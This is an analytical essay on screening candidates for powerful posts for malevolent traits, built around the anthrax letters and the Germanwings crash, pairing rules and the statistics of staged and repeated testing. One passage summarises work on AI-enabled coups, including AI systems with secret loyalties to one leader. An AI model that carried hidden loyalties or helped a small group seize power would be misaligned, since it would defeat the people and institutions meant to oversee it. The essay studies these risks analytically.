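These figures also rest on the assumption, which may be wrong, that the people the test misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people with the trait are skilled at hiding it, and that the test catches 2 of those 10 and 78 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is still 80%, but skilled concealers make up 8 of the 20 people it misses. If they are also ten times as likely as the others to misuse the post, catching 80% of the people with the trait removes only about half of the risk from that group.

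Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people are good at avoiding detection. Such people have the self-control to avoid courts and psychiatrists, know how much depends on not being found out, and have the intelligence, charm and patience to stay hidden. They may deliberately display the opposite of their real character. Many dictators, for instance, presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

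If a single missed person is enough, the usual screening tools are least reliable for the people it is most important to catch. A clever liar can give the right answers to a questionnaire or an interviewer. Former colleagues are harder to influence, but he may have charmed them or may bribe them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would again have to develop them using people who had been caught.

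Some historical evidence supports this argument. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Churchill, who knew how that had ended, said he didn't think he was wrong to trust Stalin. Harry Truman also thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann concede that politicians may say such things to hold an alliance together. A larger problem for the argument is that many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin early on. Althaus and Baumann reply that the suspicion never became common knowledge, partly because anyone who voiced it risked reprisals. But that would be a failure to act on what some people had noticed, which is a different problem from successful concealment.

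There are other reasons for doubt. Narcissists want admiration, and a man who builds a cult around himself displays his vanity. Babiak's high-scoring managers worked badly in teams, and their companies knew it. This is weak evidence, because a manager who fooled everyone would have fooled Babiak too. Self-control, intelligence and charm are also separate from malevolence. If concealing the trait requires being in the top fifth for all three, and the three are unrelated to one another and to the trait, only 1 in 125 people with the trait could conceal it. The proportion would be much higher among finalists for a powerful post, because the same qualities help people get that far.

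The argument risks becoming impossible to refute, since it predicts a lack of evidence against someone. But researchers could check some of its consequences. They could ask people with high scores to retake a test with a job at stake, and see whether the self-controlled ones lower their scores more than the impulsive ones do. They could also look at inquiries into disasters that one person caused. If the concealment argument is right, investigators should often find that nobody had seen anything wrong. If they usually find that several people had been worried, the argument is weaker, and the failure lies in what those people did about their worries. Official inquiries examined two such cases in detail, although neither man was shown to be malevolent.

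### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress in the United States. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had prepared and sent them alone. The case never went to trial. CBS News reported that Ivins died in 2008 of an apparently intentional overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him.

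His guilt remains in doubt. Arab News reported that officials acknowledged the evidence was circumstantial, although the US Attorney in Washington said he could have proved the case beyond a reasonable doubt. The National Research Council reviewed the FBI's science and judged the data insufficient for a firm conclusion, according to a headline in CIDRAP News' *Report presents details of genomic analysis in anthrax probe*. *Justice Dept. Filing Casts Doubt on Guilt of Anthrax Suspect Bruce Ivins*, by Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, reports that the Justice Department later questioned a key part of the case in one of its own filings.

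In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health records. They concluded that he had sent the letters, but a psychiatric history cannot establish that. The panel also had a conflict of interest. As emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011) objected, its leader, Gregory Saathoff, had been a consultant to the investigation. The Hospitalist notes that psychologists' ethical guidelines caution against such dual roles because they risk unintended bias. The panel's account of how Ivins kept his access is more useful, because it does not depend on whether he was guilty.

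Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before he started work at the institute. The experts found that his history should have cost him the security clearance he needed for the job, and that the information was in his medical records and available "had it been pursued", in words quoted by Good Morning America's *Report 2001 anthrax attacks preventable*. The blogger Lake (2012), in *Mar. 25,*, reproduced their list of what went wrong:

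- Ivins left critical facts out of his self-reports.
- Background investigators noticed neither his inconsistencies nor his doctors' incomplete answers, or did not follow them up. They did not request his records or interview him to clear things up.
- Clinicians who treated him did not report significant things they knew. Many of those who saw him before 2001 had no idea that he held a clearance, and would have advised against it.

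Privacy law did not prevent any of this, since Ivins had signed several waivers, though his clinicians may have believed that it did.

When the attacks happened, a psychiatrist who had not seen Ivins for two decades immediately wondered whether he was responsible, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. Ivins had attracted investigators' attention by 2004, but the FBI did not question any of his mental health providers until July 2008. CBS News reported that the Army granted him a clearance in September 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The Army took away his access to the strain used in the letters only in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggested that the FBI may have avoided a formal review of his clearance so as not to alert him.

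Part of the failure was that Ivins hid his illness from his employer. He did not disclose it on medical forms, and one of the experts told The Washington Times (2011) that they were "very impressed with his capacity to 'wall-off'". But his doctors knew about the illness, so most of the failure was in collecting and passing on information that somebody already had. There was also a failure of judgment. The psychiatrist who treated Ivins from 2000 to 2008 recommended committing him to hospital because he was suicidal and homicidal, yet still thought he should have full access to anthrax. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), the experts believed that only this commitment prevented a mass shooting.

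### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He killed himself and the other 149 people on board. The French air accident investigation agency, BEA, found that he had acted deliberately and had apparently rehearsed the settings while alone in the cockpit on the previous flight that morning.

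He had passed the airline group's selection tests in 2008, which included personality tests, and soon afterwards developed severe depression. The group's medical centre knew about this and refused to renew his medical certificate in 2009. It issued a new one after his psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, on the condition that it would become invalid if he relapsed. Doctors who knew his history examined him every year after that, the last time in July 2014, and none saw cause for concern.

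His symptoms returned that December. He saw several doctors about his eyesight and sleep, and eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. On 10 March 2015, two weeks before the crash, a physician diagnosed a possible psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. On 12 March the same physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. The pilot did not send the certificate to the airline. He flew on 35 days in his last three months, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern.

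BEA examined why nobody told the airline. The co-pilot was probably afraid of losing his profession. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his income if he became unfit to fly. His illness may also have impaired his judgment, which is a weakness of any system that relies on mentally ill people to report themselves. The doctors risked up to a year in prison for breaching confidentiality. German law allowed them to act against an imminent danger but gave no clear guidance on what counted as one, and they probably assumed that a man they had declared unfit for work would stay at home.

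As far as anyone knows, he was well at his last medical examination in July 2014, so even a perfect test would have cleared him. After December, several doctors knew the relevant facts, but the people who could have grounded him knew none of them. Like Ivins, he hid his condition from his employer while telling doctors a good deal about it. Both cases therefore support a modest version of the concealment argument, that people hide disqualifying facts from anyone who can remove them from their jobs, but not the stronger claim that dangerous people leave no trace.

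Neither case shows that psychiatric illness predicts mass killing. Both inquiries started from a disaster and worked backwards, so they could not count the people with similar records who harmed nobody. BEA cites studies in which about 10% of the general population reported a past period of depression. Suppose the same is true of 100,000 pilots, one of whom would deliberately crash an airliner. Even if that pilot was certain to have a history of depression, barring everyone with such a history would ground 9,999 harmless pilots to stop one. Most specialists BEA consulted thought that extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots would be unproductive, partly because the tests can fail when someone is hiding an illness. The experts on Ivins did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of them believes such a profile exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax*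 (2012).

A strict rule against illness could also lower the system's sensitivity by giving people more reason to hide their condition. BEA points to countries that let pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants, under close supervision, and to studies that found this benefits safety. The French nuclear industry moves employees who become unfit for their role into other work at the same pay. Such measures help with people who are ill and want to keep their jobs. They would do little about a person whose callousness causes him no distress and who never sees a doctor, so the kind of information that doctors failed to pass on might not exist for malevolence.

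### How much can one person do alone?

A pilot alone in a cockpit could kill 149 other people, and the person who mailed the anthrax letters killed five. The case for extreme caution depends on technologies that would let one person do far more harm than either of them.

Althaus and Baumann are most concerned about advanced AI and whole brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a human brain into a computer. They suggest that a dictator or his inner circle could use advanced AI to take over the world, and technology might then keep the dictator alive and in power indefinitely. A sadist in that position could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, and nobody could restrain him. Some proposals for making AI systems safe also rely on human feedback to guide the systems as they become more capable, so the character of the people giving it could matter a great deal. Althaus and Baumann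 call these scenarios speculative, and they say there is only fairly weak evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as wars between great powers.

An old objection holds that no ruler controls anything by himself. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a tyrant may drive his subjects by force but has to persuade the guards who use it. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, based his work in the 1970s on the same observation that rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and workers. On this view, Stalin was dangerous because thousands of people carried out his orders, and a test that kept him out would have left in place the party and police that made him powerful. Althaus and Baumann accept that such structures matter a great deal, but point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev inherited much of the same system and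 ideology and did far less harm.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need the consent of people who might refuse. They describe three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems. The argument requires AI that can replace nearly everyone a ruler relies on, including the people who guard and maintain the machines. Until then, someone who wants to seize a country needs many accomplices, while a microbiologist who wants to release a pathogen may need none. The number of people who have to cooperate therefore depends on the post, and institutions can sometimes increase it.

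### Requiring two people to agree

The experts who studied Ivins reported that he acknowledged being the sole custodian of the flask that held the anthrax used in the letters. An institution could require two people to open such a flask or to launch a weapon. Suppose it puts 1,000 people in 500 pairs, and a pair can do harm only if both members have the trait. If members have the trait independently of each other and all have passed the example test, the chance that both members of a given pair have it is (1/417)², or about 1 in 174,000. The chance of at least one such pair among the 500 is about 0.3%.

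| Arrangement of 1,000 people | Nobody tested | Everyone passed the example test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 posts with one holder each | over 99.99% | 91% |
| 500 posts with two holders each | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Halving the number of posts accounts for little of the improvement, since 500 posts with one tested holder each would still carry a 70% risk. Pairing untested people brings the risk just below 5%. Achieving that with 1,000 single holders would require a test with 99.6% sensitivity. Even a pair who both have the trait might never act, and they would have to want the same catastrophe.

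All of this depends on the second person being able and willing to refuse. Suppose that someone with the trait can persuade or coerce a harmless partner with probability c. A pair is then dangerous if both members have the trait, or if one has it and prevails over the other:

q² + 2q(1 − q)c

If c, the chance that someone with the trait prevails over a partner without it, is 1%, the chance of at least one dangerous pair among the 500 rises from 0.3% to 2.6%. If c is 10%, the chance is about 22%. If people with the trait always prevail, it returns to 91%, because any one of the 1,000 people is enough. A pair is more dangerous than a single appointee if c is above one half, since there are two chances to appoint someone who will dominate the other. A charming manipulator who controls a junior partner's career might well come close to that threshold. Partners of equal rank who report to different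 superiors would be harder to coerce.

The arrangement is also weaker if a holder with the trait chooses his own partner, or if the same patron appoints both, because the second person's risk may then be far higher than 1 in 417. If it is 1 in 10 whenever the first person has the trait, the chance of a pair in which both have it rises to about 11%. Drawing partners by lot would prevent this. It would also stop people who are good at hiding the trait from being paired together more often than by chance, although it would not help the test catch them.

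Aviation relies on a second person too. Regulators tolerate about a 1% risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because another pilot can take over. BEA pointed out that this reasoning fails if the second pilot is outside the cockpit or the first one is trying to crash. It proposed that the acceptable risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, but admitted that this might be hard to achieve. The Germanwings plane had two pilots and a cockpit door reinforced after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Once the captain had stepped out, that door left the co-pilot in sole control.

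Soon after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended keeping at least two crew members in the cockpit throughout a flight. The second could be a flight attendant, who could open the door and whose presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought. BEA saw potential benefits but warned that some pilots had crashed deliberately with another pilot beside them, and that letting an additional person into the cockpit created security risks. A German task force concluded that the rule increased safety, while pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that it could be abolished.

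Shared control has another drawback in posts where failing to act is also dangerous. If each holder is absent or wrongly refuses 1% of the time, a post with one holder fails to act in 1% of the cases where it should, and a post that needs two holders fails in about 2%. The difference hardly matters for a flask of anthrax, because it can stay in the freezer for another day. It matters more for an aircraft in trouble, so airlines let either pilot fly the plane alone.

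## Can repeated or staged screening overcome the problem?

The panel's candidate has failed one test, so if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 1 in 200 chance that she has the trait. The panel could give her more tests. If the tests make their mistakes independently, each failure on a test like the example multiplies the odds that she has the trait by 5. Three failures multiply the odds by 125, so odds of 1 to 999 become 125 to 999, a probability of 11%. Five failures would raise the probability to 76%.

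"Independently" here means that failing one test does not change the chance of failing another, either among people with the trait or among people without it.

A panel that gives three tests also has to decide how many an applicant must fail to be flagged. The table shows the options for 10,000 applicants, 10 of whom have the trait.

| Rule for flagging | Dangerous people flagged (of 10) | Harmless people flagged (of 9,990) | Positive predictive value |
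|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single test | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Fails at least one of three | 9.9 | 4,069 | 0.2% |
| Fails at least two of three | 9.0 | 685 | 1.3% |
| Fails all three | 5.1 | 41 | 11% |

Flagging only people who fail all three tests catches just 51% of dangerous people (0.8³). Flagging anyone who fails at least one catches 99% but wrongly flags 41% of harmless people (1 − 0.84³). The two-failure rule catches more dangerous people than a single test and flags fewer than half as many harmless ones.

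Averaging the three scores works better still, because it also uses how badly each person failed. On the bell-curve model, a cutoff on the average that catches 80% of dangerous people would wrongly flag only about 1% of the harmless. The National Research Council similarly noted that when several polygraph examiners score a chart separately, their individual quirks tend to cancel out. Examiners who see the earlier verdicts before scoring will agree more often, but their final decision will probably be less accurate.

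### When tests share their mistakes

Three interviewers may all like the same charming man. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people with the trait can charm any interviewer, and that each interview's overall sensitivity is still 80%. Suppose also that 8 of every 100 harmless people seem cold to every interviewer, and that the overall false positive rate is still 16%. Half of each interview's mistakes are then shared with the other two.

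| | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people who fail all three | 51% | 63% |
| Harmless people who fail all three | 0.4% | 8% |
| Chance that someone who failed all three is dangerous | 11% | 0.8% |
| Dangerous people who pass all three | 0.8% | 10% |
| Chance that someone who passed all three is dangerous | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 6,900 |

Most of the benefit of the extra interviews disappears. Failing three interviews is now little stronger evidence than failing one, because nearly everyone who fails all three has the cold manner. More interviews would not catch the charmers either, since they pass every one.

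Scores that the panel averages have the same problem. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two tests, among people with the same level of the trait. If each test's error has variance σ², the average of n tests has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. The average of m independent tests would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

so n tests with correlated errors are worth m independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. If the errors correlate at 0.5, even a thousand tests are worth less than two independent ones.

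| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Three tests are worth | Harmless people flagged (of 9,990) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97 | 7.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 320 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 800 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1,290 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,598 | 0.5% |

Each row uses a cut-off on the average score that catches 8 of the 10 dangerous applicants. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for tests of malevolence. It is probably high for two questionnaires with similar questions, and lower for a questionnaire and a search of court records, because a person who lies on a questionnaire cannot easily alter court records.

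### Screening in stages

Giving everyone three tests is expensive. The National Research Council distinguishes parallel testing, in which everyone takes every test, from serial testing, in which only people who fail one test take the next. Serial testing flags exactly the people who would have failed all three. For the 10,000 applicants, serial testing requires about 11,900 tests instead of 30,000, because only 1,606 people take the second test and about 260 take the third.

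Newborn screening works in stages. *Wisconsin's Screening Algorithm for the Identification of Newborns with Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* (Bialk, Lasarev and Held, 2019) describes a year of screening for a hormone disorder that affects about 1 baby in 16,000 to 20,000 and can kill within weeks. The first test measures one hormone in a dried spot of blood. It wrongly flags many babies, partly because it also reacts to similar substances and partly because premature babies have naturally high levels of the hormone. In the second stage, the laboratory uses a more precise method to measure four hormones in the same spot of blood.

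| Stage | Babies |
|---|---|
| Screened | 63,725 |
| Flagged by the first test | 472 |
| Still abnormal on the second test | 29 |
| Referred to a specialist at once | 8 |
| Confirmed to have the disorder, of those 8 | 5 |

The laboratory asked for a repeat screen for the other 21 babies whose second test was abnormal. Roughly 1% of the babies flagged by the first test had the disorder, compared with 5 of the 8 referred immediately. The second test helps so much because it separates the hormone from similar substances, whose interference was the first test's main fault.

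The laboratory also combines the measurements with a more careful rule than a simple "all" or "any". The second test yields five markers (three hormone levels and two ratios). The laboratory refers a baby at once if all five are more than three standard deviations above normal, or if any one is more than ten above. It asks for a repeat if four of the five are high. When Bialk and colleagues tried the markers on 144 babies whom the old test had wrongly flagged, none had all five high and seven had four. The laboratory had only 18 confirmed cases to check whether the rule would catch the disorder.

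Screening for a rare condition can therefore work if the evidence is strong enough. *Expanded Screening of One Million Swedish Babies with R4S and CLIR* reports on a programme that tests for a group of metabolic diseases found in 1 in 3,200 babies. The programme had a sensitivity of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.035%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,800. Of the babies it flagged, 47% had one of the diseases. Second-stage tests and better analysis later helped raise that share to 58%. About five independent failures on the example test would multiply the odds by as much as one positive result in the Swedish programme.

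Precise tests are usually too slow and costly to give to everyone, as *Development of Strategies to Decrease False Positive Results in Newborn Screening* explains, but they can be given to the few people a first test flags. However, the second test cannot find cases that the first one missed. Gerrard, Garau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers*, studied bowel screening in one region of Scotland, where people post a stool sample and those with enough blood in it are offered a colonoscopy. The first test flagged 2.7% of samples. Doctors diagnosed 546 bowel cancers in participants within two years of a test, and 257 of these (47%) were in people whose test had been negative. Some of those cancers may have grown or begun to bleed only after the test, but 121 of the 257 samples contained measurable blood below the cut-off.

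Gerrard and colleagues estimated that a lower cut-off would reduce the number of missed cancers by 28% and require about 48 more colonoscopies a week. Security screening involves the same trade-off between missing fewer cases and following up more people. The National Research Council suggested that an additional independent test could ease this trade-off by removing harmless people between the stages, but it knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could do this.

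### When the person has a reason to hide

Staged screening puts the cheapest test first, and that test is often the easiest to fool. Unlike a baby, who cannot change the hormones in its blood, a dangerous candidate can prepare for a first-stage questionnaire, and passing it may be all he needs to do. In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 people with the trait are skilled concealers, and the first test catches only 2 of those 10. Even a perfect second-stage investigation would miss the other 8, because they would never be sent to it.

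One remedy is to start with evidence the candidate does not control, such as records or the accounts of people who no longer depend on him. Another is to investigate a random sample of the people who passed. If the panel investigated 1 in 20 of the 8,394 applicants who pass the example test, it would carry out about 420 investigations and have only a 1 in 10 chance of investigating at least one of the two dangerous people among them. The direct benefit is small, but no candidate could be sure that passing the first test would end the scrutiny, and over many years the panel would learn something about whom the test misses.

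Medical screening usually ends with a diagnosis that settles the question, but an investigation into whether someone is callous has no such endpoint. According to the National Research Council, further investigation at the Department of Energy almost always cleared employees who had failed the polygraph, unless they had admitted something. Most of them were surely innocent, but the investigations would also have cleared any spy careful enough to escape detection.

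### Which evidence could move the odds furthest?

The panel would do best to add evidence that has a high likelihood ratio and whose errors differ from those of the first test. For most of the sources it might consider, nobody has measured the ratio directly, but a correlation gives a rough idea. Suppose that the trait and a rating both follow bell curves, that "dangerous" means the top 1% on the trait, and that the panel flags the worst-rated 16%. A rating that correlates with the trait at 0.3 then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and one that correlates at 0.5 has a ratio of about 4.2. A rating would need a correlation of just over 0.6 to match the example test.

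| Evidence | Best available figure | Likelihood ratio of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire with a post at stake | None for applicants to powerful posts | Not known |
| Supervisor's appraisal | Correlation of −0.41 with psychopathy among Babiak's managers | About 3.5 |
| Ratings as a team player | Correlation of −0.71 among the same managers | About 6 |
| Swedish violence questionnaire | Flags 62% of those who become violent and 6% of others | About 10, for violence |
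| Homicide conviction | 27.8% of offenders reach the PCL-R cut-off, against 1.2% of the population | About 30, for psychopathy |
| Documented cruelty or fraud without a conviction | None | Not known |

The figures for managers and for homicide are probably too high, because the raters already knew how the people they were rating had behaved. The homicide figure also has no practical use for the panel, because its finalists are unlikely to include anyone convicted of homicide.

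Documented conduct could be the strongest evidence, because a finding that almost never turns up in the records of harmless people has a very low false positive rate. In an invented example where investigators would find proof of serious cruelty to subordinates in the past of 30% of dangerous candidates and 0.1% of harmless ones, finding it would multiply the odds that a candidate is dangerous by 300. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that she is harmless, dividing those odds by only about 1.4, because most dangerous candidates would have a clean record too.

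Reports from past colleagues lie somewhere between questionnaires and records. People who are cruel to subordinates often find it hard to hide it for years, and some change jobs whenever they become known for it. But a powerful person may be able to guess who criticised him and retaliate, and a narcissist's admirers may praise him sincerely. Ten of his current staff could all have the same fear of him, so their ten reports may be worth little more than one. Former subordinates from several of his past jobs are less likely to share a reason for staying silent.

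Some researchers hope to measure reactions that people cannot easily control, such as brain activity or how much their pupils widen at a distressing picture. Small studies of prisoners and psychiatric patients have found weaker reactions in people who score high on psychopathy. The differences tend to be small, and nobody knows the likelihood ratio of these measures for applicants to powerful posts.

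Suppose the panel's candidate has failed the example test and investigators then interview her former subordinates. If the subordinates' reports have a likelihood ratio of 5 and their errors are independent of the test's, unfavorable reports raise the chance that she has the trait from 0.5% to 2.4%, so she still probably does not have it. Favorable reports lower the chance to about 1 in 840.

### A fixed cut-off or one piece of information?

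Advocates of testing for malevolence have proposed two ways of using the results. An institution could reject everyone above a certain score, or it could give decision-makers the score as one piece of information among others. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* mentions a version of the first, making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office. The second would be easier to introduce, and some advocates see it as a step toward binding limits. They argue that even a noisy measure is probably better than none, since employers already judge character informally and haphazardly.

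A fixed cut-off discards a lot of information because it treats everyone who fails alike. The example test's likelihood ratio of 5 is an average over all of them. On the bell-curve model, a score just above the cut-off multiplies the odds that someone is dangerous by only about 1.15, while a score three standard deviations above the average for harmless people multiplies them by about 46. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who barely fails has about a 1 in 870 chance of being dangerous, and someone with the higher score has about a 1 in 23 chance.

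Discretion can reintroduce shared errors. A panel that likes a candidate can explain away a high score, and the candidates it likes best may be the charming ones the test was meant to catch. A panel can also use the score selectively against someone it dislikes. A fixed rule is easier to audit. An institution could combine a fixed rule with discretion by requiring an independent investigation of everyone above a certain score and a written reason for appointing any of them.

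A more basic objection is that a good enough measure may not exist. Sceptics who have worked on faking in personality tests point out that measures that are hard to manipulate tend to be much noisier than ordinary questionnaires, so the questionnaires often predict individual behaviour better even though people flatter themselves. Stronger measures, such as collecting everything a person has written online without their permission, could be unacceptably invasive. Psychologists have also long studied ways to prevent faking, such as making people choose between equally flattering statements, so there may be few easy improvements left.

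Advocates answer that questionnaires people can fake are still useful in anonymous research, where nobody gains by lying, even if they are worse than useless for selection. They add that an institution could afford several expensive measures for a few extremely powerful posts, ideally measures with unrelated errors. Some police forces already test integrity by staging a temptation without telling the officer it is a test. Limiting the measures to a few posts answers the objection about cost, but the approach still depends on finding measures whose errors are unrelated. If only noisy measures exist, using the score as information is easier to defend than applying a fixed cut-off, since most people just above the cut-off would be there by chance.

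### Checking people throughout a career

People change after they are appointed. The Germanwings co-pilot, for example, fell ill again months after his last medical examination. An institution can repeat its checks, but each repetition gives harmless people another chance to fail. If a check has a false positive rate of f and its errors are independent each time, a harmless person has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of failing at least one of n checks.

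| False positive rate per check | After 1 check | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

If the example test were given every year, almost everyone would fail at least once in a thirty-year career. If the same harmless people tend to fail each time, fewer people are flagged, but each repetition also adds less evidence. Giving the same questionnaire thirty times, with errors that correlate at 0.8, provides about as much evidence as 1.2 independent tests.

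Setting the cut-off so that few people fail prevents many of these false positives, but it allows a dangerous person to pass repeatedly. The National Research Council judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three polygraph tests over 15 years under a protocol like the FBI's. That protocol left fewer than 1% of staff with unresolved results. A test with the polygraph's laboratory accuracy and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 21% of spies each time. Even if the three results were independent, a spy would have a 49% chance of passing all three tests.

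The United States has largely replaced periodic reinvestigation of its vetted staff with "continuous vetting", an ongoing form of staged screening. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether an alert is valid and worth investigating before anyone rules on the person's clearance.

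According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), continuous vetting covered 78% of the vetted workforce by the end of June 2026, and the agency had stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The council, which oversees the reform, nevertheless rated progress on managing risk as "Poor", citing delays in improving the checks.

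The number of alerts has strained the later stages. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that the system produced more than 100,000 alerts requiring review between April and June 2025, compared with about 30,000 a quarter two years earlier, though enrolment had also grown. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) report that the backlog of alerts tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractor employees from moving to new posts, so an alert can harm an employee even if investigators eventually dismiss it.

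*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by Jones on a recruitment site for people with security clearances, cites an official rate of about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. If alerts fell on people at random, 37% of staff would have at least one in ten years and 74% in thirty. The real shares are probably lower, since one person with debts or a drinking problem may cause several alerts.

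Figures from ExecutiveGov imply a total enrolment of about 3.8 million, so this rate would produce roughly 170,000 alerts a year. If 1 in 10,000 enrolled people were a serious threat and each of them caused an alert within the year, about 1 alert in 450 would concern such a person. Many of the other alerts would accurately report an arrest or an unpaid debt, and would be false positives only if the target is espionage or something equally grave.

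Repeating these checks is more useful than repeating a questionnaire, because each check can find something that happened since the last one. The checks also gather documented conduct, which may be the strongest evidence in the comparison above. But the databases contain arrests and debts, so they would miss a cruel official who is solvent and breaks no law.
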